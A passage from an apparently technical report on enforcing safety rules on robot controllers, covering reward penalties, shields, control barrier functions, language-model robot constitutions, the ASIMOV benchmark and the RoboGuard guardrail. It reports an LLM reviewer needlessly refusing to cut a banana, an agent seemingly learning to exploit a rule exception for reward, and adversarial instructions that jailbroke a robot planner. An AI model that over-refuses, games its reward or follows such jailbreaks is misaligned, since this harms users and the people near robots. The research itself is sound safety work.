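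Learned models could recognise dangerous situations, but could hardly tell which of the 16 movements was safe. Models trained to score movements ranked a safe one above an unsafe one about 55–56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that predicted the future explicitly did little or no better. Shan and colleagues' network did well on a test that included pairs of movements from the same starting point, but the researchers had deliberately altered movements to cause hazards, which may have made the differences easier to detect.

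Perfect prediction was also sensitive to small errors and too slow. A typical error of about 3 mm in object positions removed 70% of the safety gain on one set of tasks and 34% on another. When the proposed movement was unsafe, comparing the alternatives took 5 to 8 seconds, but the robot had only a quarter of a second. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) keeps the computation predictable by having a learned model rank a fixed number of proposals, though Bolla notes that the paper did not test whether the ranking works.

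For one of the control networks, Bolla recovered most of the gain without ranking the network's proposals. If the simulator predicted that the first proposal would be unsafe, the robot tried one of two simple lifting movements instead. For now, a learned model therefore seems more useful for triggering a prepared fallback than for choosing freely among actions.

These tests involved robot arms handling objects, so they do not show whether a learned model could predict where a resident will walk. Such a model also learns to recognise only the harms labelled in its training data. It might correctly predict an image of the robot standing in a resident's bedroom, but without a record of consent it could not determine whether the robot should be there.

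## Enforcing rules on learned controllers

Neural networks increasingly control robots' movements as well as predicting the results. An engineer could add the line "if the resident has not consented, stop at the door" to a hand-written controller, but a learned controller has no line of code where this rule could go. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts together, and no single weight stands for a bedroom or for consent.

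Training usually takes one of two forms. In imitation learning, a program adjusts the weights until the controller's movements resemble recorded demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to choose those that bring the highest total reward. Training produces a policy, which maps each situation to an action.

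Engineers can still apply a rule to a learned controller by changing the reward, limiting the actions the policy can choose from, or correcting the final command to the motors.

### Penalties for breaking rules

Taking away reward for each violation requires deciding when to penalise the controller and by how much. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a car that may not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. To penalise the correct actions, a program must encode that turning right counts as proceeding, that the permission overrides the ban, and what counts as unsafe. Neufeld therefore used a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic to check each action during training.

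The test was a version of the arcade game Pac-Man, which researchers often use for this purpose. Pac-Man moves through a maze eating food pellets and avoiding two ghosts. "Power pellets" briefly make the ghosts edible, and eating a ghost earns 200 points. A "vegan" rule forbids eating ghosts, so the agent has to give up reward to obey. Neufeld found that the penalties worked whatever their size.

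Rewarding compliance would have a different effect from penalising violations. A care-home robot complies with R2, the rule about going to residents who may have fallen, whenever nobody has fallen. If it earned points for each moment of compliance, it could collect more by working more slowly. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) therefore uses only penalties.

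Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler applied this method to neural networks in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026). They write the condition for breaking each rule in temporal logic and convert it into an automaton. When the automaton detects a violation, the agent loses points. The network also receives the automaton's current state, so it can learn rules that depend on earlier events. Without rules, one agent ate 3.7 ghosts per game. With the "vegan" penalty for eating ghosts, it ate fewer than 0.01 per game and won 93% of its games, although its average score fell from 1,490 to 869.

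Conflicting rules were harder to enforce. The researchers added a higher-priority rule that Pac-Man must eat a ghost before scoring 100 points. One learning algorithm broke this rule in 4% of games and won 82% of them. Another, using the same penalties, broke it in 41% and won 18%. The researchers had tuned the penalties for the first algorithm, so the result suggests penalties that work for one algorithm may fail for another.

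Tuning also takes a lot of computing time. The researchers tried 100 combinations of penalties for each set of rules and trained five policies for each combination. The longest training runs took about five hours per policy, so tuning for one set of rules could take up to about 2,500 hours on one processor core. Changing a rule means training again.

They chose not to rank the rules strictly, because a self-driving car that put avoiding collisions first would never leave the garage. Their penalties allow a large improvement on a minor rule to outweigh a slight worsening on a major one. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) instead constrains the policy with norms written in a temporal logic that includes probabilities. A rule in this logic could limit the chance of an unauthorised entry to one in 1,000.

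A penalty makes violations rarer but does not rule them out, especially in situations unlike those in training. It also depends on accurate labels. If the software that detects consent missed refusals during training, the robot would learn that entering after a refusal carries no penalty, and correcting the detector later would not remove what the robot had learned.

### How a shield looks ahead

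A shield limits the policy's actions instead of its reward. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, construct one before the robot starts learning:

1. They translate a temporal-logic rule into an automaton that tracks whether the robot has broken it.
2. They build a simplified model of the environment, covering everything that could happen after each action.
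3. They combine the two, so that each state records both the situation and the status of the rule.
4. They treat the result as a game in which the environment tries to make the robot break the rule. A program marks every state in which the rule is broken as lost. It then marks any state from which the environment could force the robot into a lost one, and repeats this until it finds no more.
5. While the robot runs, the shield removes any action that could lead to a lost state.

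The worked example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litres per second flow out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The combined model has 602 states.

The resulting shield stops the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, and at 2 litres per second with no outflow, that would fill a tank holding 94 litres. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the controller was allowed to reopen the valve.

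A shield for R1 would have to look ahead in the same way. A resident might withdraw consent while the robot is approaching the door, and a veto at the threshold would come too late to stop it. The robot would therefore have to approach slowly enough to stop before the threshold, even if it currently had consent.

The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions, or it can replace any unsafe action the learner chooses. Replacement also works with a finished policy that nobody can retrain. But the shield has to stay on after training, because the learner may keep choosing unsafe actions that the shield has always replaced.

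Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields only in simulations. A car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of the test. In Seaquest, a submarine game, a shield enforced rules about when to surface and did not lower performance. In several tests, the shielded agents also learned faster.

The guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model assumes. If 3 litres per second flowed into the tank, it could overflow even though the shield was working as designed. People are harder to model. If the model includes the possibility that a resident steps in front of the robot at any moment, the shield may forbid almost all movement nearby, but if the model excludes it, the guarantee fails when a resident does so.

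### The normative supervisor

Engineers compute shields in advance using temporal logic, which has no operator for obligation. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) introduced a rule layer that instead applies defeasible deontic logic while the agent runs. In the paper's Pac-Man example, the layer turns the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into facts before each move. A theorem prover then works out which moves the rules forbid, and the policy selects the move it ranks highest from the rest.

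The rule "do not eat ghosts" does not refer to any of Pac-Man's five actions (stopping or moving in one of four directions), so the supervisor adds rules that link these actions to eating a ghost. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if an edible ghost could be in the next cell when Pac-Man arrives.

If every move breaks a rule, the supervisor finds the least bad ones by scoring each move by the number of rules applied minus the number defeated. It then passes the highest-scoring moves to the policy. This score treats all rules as equally important, so in a care home the supervisor could choose one serious violation over two trivial ones unless the designers added weights.

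Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, tested the supervisor over 1,000 games for each set of rules, using a policy that had learned to eat ghosts:

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
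| Eat no ghosts and avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

In Pac-Man, the vegan rule, which forbids eating any ghost, cut the number of ghosts eaten by 98% with almost no effect on wins. Switching to a rule that protects only blue ghosts did not require retraining the policy. The theorem prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average, though finding the least bad move took about 46 milliseconds.

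Most of the remaining violations happened when edible ghosts approached Pac-Man from both sides in a corridor. The supervisor checks only the next move, so it does not prevent Pac-Man from entering such a trap. A rule against eating power pellets solved this, because the ghosts never became edible, but it made the agent play much worse. The policy had learned without this rule and kept recommending routes that the supervisor blocked, sometimes leaving Pac-Man stuck until a ghost ate it. The last set of rules made winning impossible, because some of the food was inside the forbidden areas.

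The agents trained with penalties in 2026 violated the vegan rule less often, even though they played in a smaller maze where ghosts are harder to avoid. Training can teach an agent to stay out of traps, but a filter is much easier to change. A robot could use both, with penalties during training and a filter afterwards.

Exceptions can also create bad incentives. In another test, Pac-Man was free to eat any ghost once it had eaten one. It broke the rule 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts in all. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra reward taught it to get into situations where eating a ghost was unavoidable. The evidence is weak, since Pac-Man had eaten 43 ghosts under the ordinary vegan rule and the difference between 43 and 55 violations could be chance. Designers should still be careful with such rules, because a cleaning robot that could earn reward for tidying any room it had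 already entered without consent would have a reason to enter.

### Control barrier functions

Pac-Man has five possible moves, but a robot can travel at any speed in any direction. Engineers often correct such continuous commands with a control barrier function, a method that Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed with cars in mind. The function h measures how far the robot is from breaking a rule. It is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The robot must satisfy:

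dh/dt ≥ −α·h

Here dh/dt is how fast h is changing, and α is a rate constant the designer chooses. The closer the robot is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person and is now 2 metres away. Then h = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 metres. If α is 1 per second, h may fall by at most 1.5 metres per second, so the robot can approach a stationary person at up to 1.5 m/s. The maximum speed is 0.5 m/s at a distance of 1 metre and zero at 0.5 metres.

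A program compares each command from the policy with this limit and finds the closest command that satisfies it. A command of 1 m/s towards the person is within the limit, so the program doesn't change it. If the command is 2 m/s towards the person and 1 m/s sideways, the program reduces the speed towards the person to 1.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

The same calculation applies when the person is moving. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s from 2 metres away, the robot may approach at only 0.5 m/s. At the 0.5-metre limit, it would have to back away at 1 m/s. If its motors are too slow or there is a wall behind it, no command satisfies the condition. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies how to predict whether safety and motor limits will conflict, for robots and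 vehicles with simple dynamics.

The robot must also be able to brake hard enough. If it approaches a stationary person at the maximum speed, it has to slow down at 1.5 m/s² when it is 2 metres away. If its brakes can slow it at only 1 m/s², the designer needs a smaller α or a function that accounts for braking.

A barrier can also make a robot leave a place where it should not be. For R1, h could be the robot's distance from the doorway, negative inside the room, and the barrier would be active only without consent. If a resident withdraws consent when the robot is 1 metre inside, h is −1, so the condition requires the robot to move towards the corridor at 1 m/s or more. This avoids trapping the robot in the bedroom, as a veto can.

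But the method corrects one command at a time and does not plan a route. If a person stands directly between the robot and its destination, the robot may stop half a metre away and stay there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted stopping points and cases where the robot goes round in circles.

### Vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the cabinet", and output a robot's movements directly. They learn largely from demonstrations, so they have no explicit rule against hitting things on the way.

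In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a barrier to one of these models, π0.5, without retraining it. In their system, AEGIS, a vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way. Other software locates that object with depth cameras and encloses it in one ellipsoid and the robot's gripper in another. The barrier keeps the two ellipsoids apart. Correcting a command takes 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2% of each control cycle.

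In tests on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with everyday objects as obstacles, AEGIS raised the share of attempts without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9% and the share that completed the task from 57.8% to 67.5%. Avoiding collisions helped the robot complete tasks because, without AEGIS, it often knocked over objects that then hid its target. On long tasks, however, the completion rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

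Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the software identifies the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids fully enclose both. Most of the remaining collisions came from perception errors, such as choosing the wrong object or underestimating its size. The barrier also protected only the gripper, so other parts of the arm could hit things.

The loss on long tasks probably has a different cause. A correction can push the arm into positions that were rare in the training data, such as unusually high above the table, and the model may not know how to continue from there. Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to solve this by guiding the arm around the obstacle and back to its original path. They also reran AEGIS and counted the attempts that were both successful and free of collisions:

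| Method | No collision | Task completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, rerun | 64.7% | 62.8% | 47.2% |
| With route guidance | 69.1% | 65.0% | 49.7% |

The last column is the most useful because a robot that finishes its job after hitting something has not followed the rule. AEGIS finished the job without hitting anything less than half the time. Route guidance added only about eight successes in 320 attempts, which could be due to chance, and it lowered the combined rate on one of the four groups of tasks from 73.8% to 67.5%.

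Applying the barrier earlier may work better. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies it while the model generates a sequence of movements, instead of correcting each movement afterwards. On SafeLIBERO, this method avoided collisions in 82.8% of attempts and completed 81.6% of tasks. If both figures cover the same attempts, at least 64% of attempts completed the task without a collision.

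Other researchers change the model itself. SafeVLA, a 2025 method by Borong Zhang and colleagues, adds safety constraints to reinforcement learning. Such training typically limits the average amount of harm and raises the penalty while the robot exceeds that limit, so a robot could stay within it and still seriously injure somebody once. *SafeDojo* (2026) does this training with a learned world model, which can keep the robot's mistakes from damaging real objects. Hu and colleagues object that retraining takes a lot of resources and that the resulting model still has no hard limit on what it does.

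Training and barriers can compensate for each other's weaknesses. Hu and colleagues suggest adding training data from the unfamiliar positions a barrier pushes the arm into, so that the model learns to finish the task from there. The barrier would remain for cases the training did not cover.

All these tests concern collisions. According to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), Brunke and colleagues have also used barriers for "semantic" constraints, which depend on what an object is as well as where it is. For example, a robot might have to keep a cup of water away from a laptop but not from a sink. A barrier could similarly enforce R1 if other software supplied the record of consent.

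## Rules interpreted by language models

The methods described so far need an engineer to turn each rule into a formula, a penalty or a barrier before the robot can use it. A language model can instead take the rule as an ordinary sentence. In 2009, roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws "are in English", as Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. By 2025, an engineer could paste such rules in front of the model's instructions.

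### Planning and reviewing in words

A language model that plans for a robot needs a description of the surroundings and a list of functions the robot can carry out, such as going to a named place. It turns the user's request into a series of calls to these functions, and other software produces the movements. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 works roughly this way. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), it plans the steps of a job, follows the robot's progress on video and leaves the movements to a vision-language-action model.

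A language model can also review plans. It receives the rules, the scene and a proposed instruction, and outputs whether the instruction breaks a rule. Sermanet and colleagues' reviewer also gives a reason, the rule's number and a safer alternative.

With either method, the care-home robot can use R1 without anyone defining "consent", because the model interprets the word each time it applies the rule. This saves the engineer much of the work, but the engineer no longer controls which interpretation the robot uses. A planner that is given R2 can propose going to a resident who may have fallen, but a reviewer that only rejects plans cannot.

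Sermanet and colleagues tested a reviewer on live tabletop video. It correctly rejected using a knife on a hand, citing a rule against harming living things. It cited the same rule when it rejected cutting an egg, a decision some people would agree with. It also once refused to let the user cut a banana because it classed the banana as fragile. A programmer would probably never have put bananas on a list of fragile items, but could have found and deleted the entry. Correcting the reviewer would require rewording the rule and testing it again.

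### Writing a robot constitution

A robot constitution is a list of natural-language rules for the model that plans or reviews a robot's actions. Google's AutoRT, an early example published in 2024, used a language model to propose tasks for robots and check those tasks against hand-written rules about safety and the robots' physical limits. Sermanet and colleagues objected that hand-written rules cannot cover the many rare ways things go wrong.

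They therefore generated rules from examples:

1. They took a harmless photograph of a home or office from videos recorded by robots and people.
2. A vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw.
3. An image generator made the change.
4. Gemini described several situations that the new picture might show, and wrote good, bad and neutral instructions for each. A chainsaw may be suitable for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing a table.
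5. It also wrote rules against the bad instructions, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

The same method can produce rules from accident records. Sermanet and colleagues wrote test questions from US hospital injury reports, but the robot constitutions they tested came from the images.

This process produces far too many rules, many of them nearly identical. The best way to combine them was to go through the list and add a rule to the constitution only if it was not already covered and caused no ethical conflict.

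A language model can then amend the rules. It invents a case in which following a rule would be wrong, rewrites the rule to handle that case, and repeats this until it finds no more such cases. For example, a robot that strictly obeyed Asimov's First Law might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead. This is similar to adding defeaters to a SLEEC rule, except that the model both finds and writes the exceptions.

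People still need to read generated constitutions. For example, rule 17 of one 64-rule constitution requires the robot to "obtain consent before performing any actions". Taken literally, this would stop the care-home robot from helping an unconscious resident. Under rule 1, the robot should always put human safety first, and a good model would probably give that rule priority. But the constitution does not specify which rule takes priority, whereas a formal specification would have to.

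### The ASIMOV benchmark

Sermanet and colleagues tested constitutions on a set of questions they called the ASIMOV benchmark. Each question gives an instruction and describes a situation, often with an image. Some questions come from the altered photographs, and others come from hospital reports or science fiction. People labelled 1,140 of the 2,273 instructions in the evaluation set. The "alignment rate" is the share of the model's answers that match the human labels.

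The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro answer the questions both normally and with an instruction to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution. The instruction simulates tampering with the model.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Reversed values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
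| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 128 generated rules | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
| The same 128 rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The main result is a rise in the average from 58.6% to 84.3%. Most of that increase comes from the reversed test, where a model without a constitution has only its reversed values to follow. In the normal test, the best generated constitution added only 4.1 percentage points.

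Even this smaller gain is uncertain, because the researchers asked the model a different question when it had no constitution. It had to say whether an instruction was undesirable, which Sermanet and colleagues admit is more ambiguous than whether it violates a text. The wording clearly matters, since a one-line constitution called "No Rules" reduced the normal score to 64.8%. Sermanet and colleagues also compared 339 constitutions on the same benchmark, so part of the best one's lead may be due to luck.

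Amendments improved the generated rules but made Asimov's laws perform worse in both tests. Longer constitutions tended to do better in the reversed test, probably because specific rules depend less on the model's own values. For example, a well-meaning model and a malicious one would interpret "do not leave the fenced area" in much the same way, but they would interpret "do what a good person would do" differently.

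The effect of a constitution also depends on which model uses it. On the questions from hospital reports, Asimov's laws raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 90.6% to 92.0% but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 89.7% to 87.6%. These differences are small, but they show that a constitution tested with one model needs to be retested before it is used with another.

Sermanet and colleagues also had a second model review unsafe commands from a subverted driving model. With no constitution or other help, the reviewer answered correctly in five of seven situations. With step-by-step reasoning and a reminder that the situation was real, it answered correctly in all seven, still without a constitution. Seven cases are too few to rank the methods, but they suggest that having an independent reviewer may matter as much as the constitution it reads.

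### Newer models and harder tests

A second version, ASIMOV-2.0, tests more of the abilities a robot needs. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 images, each image paired with a rule about the robot's body. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests the leading models of September 2025 on it.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging actions, with a best score of 74% for predicting how an action would change the risk and 66% for predicting how severe an injury could be afterwards. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text, and GPT-5 was 40% less accurate.

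The image test most resembles following a constitution, because each model received a rule in plain language. In one example, the robot must use two arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg and must not lift anything heavier, and the model had to point to the objects the robot could lift. Models broke their rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Applying these simply worded rules required judging from a picture how heavy an object was, or whether it would twist out of the gripper.

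Models broke fewer rules when they reasoned longer before answering, and small models improved the most. Jindal and colleagues also trained a Gemini robotics model on 200 examples in which it listed every object and checked each one against the rule. It then broke fewer rules than any of the other models, and its reasoning was half as long.

Models have improved since then. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It stopped a humanoid robot when a person approached and resumed work once the person left. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

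*LEASH* (2026) tested six current models controlling robots and found harm rates from 9.06% to 76.92%. It proposes a safety layer with three checkpoints that use the same safety policy as the planner. This prevents the checkpoints from applying different rules, but a badly worded policy would cause errors at all of them.

Later tests also measure more than yes-or-no answers. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) argues that accept-or-refuse judgements, which the first ASIMOV benchmark relied on, are not enough to assess how a robot responds to risk. The newest version of Google's benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). For R1, a robot that is unsure whether a resident said "yes" would often be right to ask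 again.

Timing is still a problem. When Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the last moment at which a robot could prevent an injury, its average error was up to 0.75 seconds. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that this test uses recorded videos and does not measure a real robot's full delay between seeing the danger and stopping.

### RoboGuard

A model that interprets a rule can also write the result down as a formula for ordinary software to enforce. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a rule layer called RoboGuard that does this:

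1. Before the robot starts work, a designer gives RoboGuard a few general rules and a list of the robot's functions. In the experiments, the rules were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to avoid potentially hazardous areas.
2. While the robot works, RoboGuard receives its world model as a graph. The graph lists places and objects, which places connect, and where the robot can reach each object.
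3. A language model applies each rule in turn to the graph and writes constraints in linear temporal logic. This model never sees the user's instructions, so nobody can use them to talk it out of a rule.
4. Software translates the planner's proposal into a sequence of the same basic statements that the constraints use, such as "go to region 1".
5. Other software converts the constraints into an automaton and feeds it the plan one action at a time.
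6. If the automaton finishes in an accepting state, the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces the plan with the safety constraints.

Suppose the care-home robot's world model shows a resident in bedroom 4 and no record of consent. The protected model might apply the general privacy rule by generating G(¬goto(bedroom_4)), which means the robot must never go to bedroom 4. The planner proposes going along the corridor, entering bedroom 4 and looking at the bed. Entering bedroom 4 moves the automaton into a state from which it can never reach an accepting state, so RoboGuard rejects the plan.

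RoboGuard's published algorithm returns either the whole proposed plan or only the constraints, although Ravichandran and colleagues say that RoboGuard follows the plan as closely as safety allows. One forbidden step at the end would therefore remove all the harmless steps before it from the plan. If the constraints are all prohibitions, the robot can satisfy them by doing nothing, which would be the wrong response to a fall.

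### What the theorem guarantees

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that, whatever the planner proposes, the second half of RoboGuard always returns a safe plan, meaning one that satisfies the constraints from step 3. The proof works because every plan is finite and corresponds to exactly one formula, so the automaton can always check it.

The guarantee therefore depends on whether those constraints match what the designer meant by the general rules. If the protected model fails to write a constraint for bedroom 4, the automaton will work as designed and still approve a plan to enter it. The constraints also depend on an accurate world model, because no constraint will protect the privacy of a resident who is missing from the graph.

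The experiments tested this dependence. The planner used GPT-4o, as did RoboGuard's protected model. The researchers wrote 70 harmful requests, including ones to block an emergency exit, and tried each in three kinds of simulated surroundings. The table gives the share that led to an unsafe plan:

| Instructions | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 1.3% | 0.2% |
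| Adversarial instructions written for the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Adversarial instructions written with full knowledge of RoboGuard's constraints and the world model | Not tested | 5.2% |

The planner already refused almost all plain harmful requests, so RoboGuard made the most difference when someone deliberately tried to misuse the robot. It did not block any of the ten safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped all 35 harmful requests, though a sample this small can't rule out a failure rate of several per cent.

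The enforcement follows the constraints exactly, so the failures came from missing or wrong constraints. Some rules were complicated, for example because they involved the order of events. Others needed subtle judgements, such as recognising that a hammer can be a weapon.

Step-by-step reasoning made these errors less common. In tests in an office building, 4.3% of plans were unsafe with it and 12.8% without it. Making the model's output more random had no effect with step-by-step reasoning, but raised the rate to 25.7% without it.

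Changing the language model can also weaken the guard. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) repeated the 70-request test with a small, fast model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. RoboGuard let through seven unsafe requests. A simpler method, in which a model judges the plan directly, let through two, and the paper's own method let through none. The difference between two and seven could be chance, but the results don't suggest that adding formal logic makes up for a weaker interpreter.

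### From words to limits on motion

RoboGuard checks actions such as "go to bedroom 4", but some rules depend on how a robot moves. In Brunke and colleagues' 2025 system, a language model generates constraints that suit the scene, such as keeping a cup of water away from a laptop, and a control barrier function turns them into limits on the robot arm's movement.

For example, the model might output the constraint that a full cup must not pass over the laptop. The barrier would slow the arm as the cup approached the laptop's edge and stop it before the cup crossed. If the cup is empty, the model can omit the constraint and the arm can take the shortest path. An ordinary collision barrier would treat full and empty cups the same way.

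A missing constraint is as serious here as in RoboGuard, because the barrier does not protect against a hazard that the model omitted. Ravichandran and colleagues also object that people cannot edit the constraints while the robot is running.

### Two designs from 2026

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, use a much smaller language model to score the risk of a task for a robot arm. They trained it on short descriptions of everyday actions that people had labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. The governor reads a description of the robot's task and calculates:

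R = 0.6p + 0.2u + 0.2v

Here p is the estimated probability that the task is unacceptable, u is the model's uncertainty, and v is the variance of the two probabilities it outputs. If R reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe pose instead of doing the task.

With only two categories, R always rises when p rises, so the two extra terms, u and v, affect where the threshold falls but never which of two tasks scores higher.

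The model correctly classified about 73% of the descriptions set aside for testing. It missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones, or about a third, and wrongly flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones. The governor therefore failed more often by allowing unacceptable actions than by blocking acceptable ones, although the researchers call it conservative. The model's errors on the training examples kept shrinking while its performance on new ones got worse, a sign that it was memorising the training examples.

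They also ran the governor on simulated task descriptions for a robot arm, and tasks that could hurt somebody got higher scores. But the governor takes only text as input, so it can't detect a person the description leaves out. The published algorithm also has no explicit rules, so a care home could not add R1 without retraining the model.

The second design keeps interpretation out of the rule layer. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, let a language model plan but check each action against hand-written policies. Each skill has a description of the permissions it needs, its risk and how to undo it. The layer can allow an action, modify it, deny it or refer it to a person. For example, it may modify a grasp by reducing its force and speed when people share the workspace. The layer then monitors the action and can pause it if somebody walks in.

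In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions and no authorised ones. The checks before each action took 0.47 millionths of a second. Once an action was under way, the layer detected 61.3% of violations, but only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close.

The last two figures provide little information about real robots, because the researchers preset the probability of detection, at 60% on average. The layer also monitored for nearby people only in the setting meant for shared spaces. The comparison with earlier systems is also weak. The "AutoRT-style" and "RoboGuard-style" versions were simple rule checkers with no monitoring, so they detected no violations during an action. The real RoboGuard writes a new constraint when a person appears in its world model.

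### Compared with hand-written specifications

| | Hand-written specification | Language model applies the rules | Language model writes constraints, software enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Cases that somebody listed | Many unlisted hazards, but errors about the robot's physical limits | Unlisted hazards that appear in the world model |
| Predictability | Same facts, same verdict | Varies with the model and the wording | Varies when writing constraints, fixed when enforcing them |
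| Latency | Microseconds to milliseconds | Can take seconds | Slow when the surroundings change, fast for each plan |
| Audit | Exact, but needs an expert | Readable rules, but uncertain reasons for a verdict | People can inspect each constraint |

The best reason to use a language model is that it can cover hazards too numerous to list, such as Sermanet and colleagues' examples of soft toys on hot stoves and peanuts for people with allergies. Hand-written rules are better for limits that engineers already know. If a robot cannot lift more than 20 kg, a force sensor and one line of code are more reliable than a model estimating weight from a picture.

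Specifications are more predictable than rules interpreted by a language model. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, calculate that a robot making 10,000 movements a day would still make 100 mistakes a day if it acted as intended 99% of the time. The best constitution's score of 87.7% can't be converted into a daily error rate, because the benchmark deliberately concentrates on difficult cases, but it is still far too low for a model to be the only protection at a bedroom door.

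A slow language model does not have to delay every decision. RoboGuard's constraints depend on the rules and the surroundings but not on the plan, so the robot could prepare them whenever its world model changes and check each plan against them almost instantly. This would not help when a resident suddenly steps into the robot's path, so a faster controller has to handle that.

Anyone can read a constitution, but the highest-scoring one is hard to audit because it has almost 300,000 characters, roughly 50,000 words. A constitution of 32 rules and about 12,500 characters scored 82.3%, only two points lower, and staff could read it in half an hour. They would still struggle to predict how changing a sentence would affect the results. When a rule is written as a formula, a program can search for conflicts before a change takes effect, but staff who edit a constitution would have to rerun the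 test questions and hope that these included the cases affected by the edit.

The rule a model cites for its verdict may also be a poor guide to how it reached that verdict. In Junca and Junca's tests, Gemini described people collapsing and then answered "no fall". RoboGuard's constraints are a better guide, because the software enforces exactly what they state.

For R1, the care home could have a language model draft a constraint for each room when the robot is installed. Staff could correct the drafts and store them as fixed formulas that take consent as an input from the robot's records. The robot would then need the model only for situations the formulas do not cover, such as a visitor asleep in the lounge, and could ask staff before acting on a new constraint.

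## What formal verification can prove about a rule-governed robot

A care home that stores R1 as a fixed formula still has to trust the program that applies it. Staff can test the program only in situations they think of. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program, or a model of it, meets its specification in every situation the model allows. For rule layers, researchers have mostly used model checking, in which software searches every state the model can reach.

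### Model checking a small agent

Suppose that a BDI agent controls the care-home robot while it waits at a resident's door with a glass of water. The agent wants to deliver the water, and at each step it checks the consent record. It has two rules:

- If it believes that the resident consents and has not yet decided to enter, it forms the intention to enter.
- If it intends to enter, it enters.

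Each state combines the agent's belief about consent with its intention:

| State | Believes the resident consents? | Intends to enter? | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Wait |
| 2 | Yes | No | Form the intention |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Enter |
| 4 | No | Yes | Enter |

The property to test is R1, G(enter → consent), where "consent" now means that the agent believes the resident consents. The checker starts with the agent having no intention and tries both inputs. If the agent doesn't believe that the resident consents, it waits, and the property holds. If the agent does believe it, it forms the intention to enter, and the checker supplies the next input. If the resident still consents, the agent enters, and the property holds.

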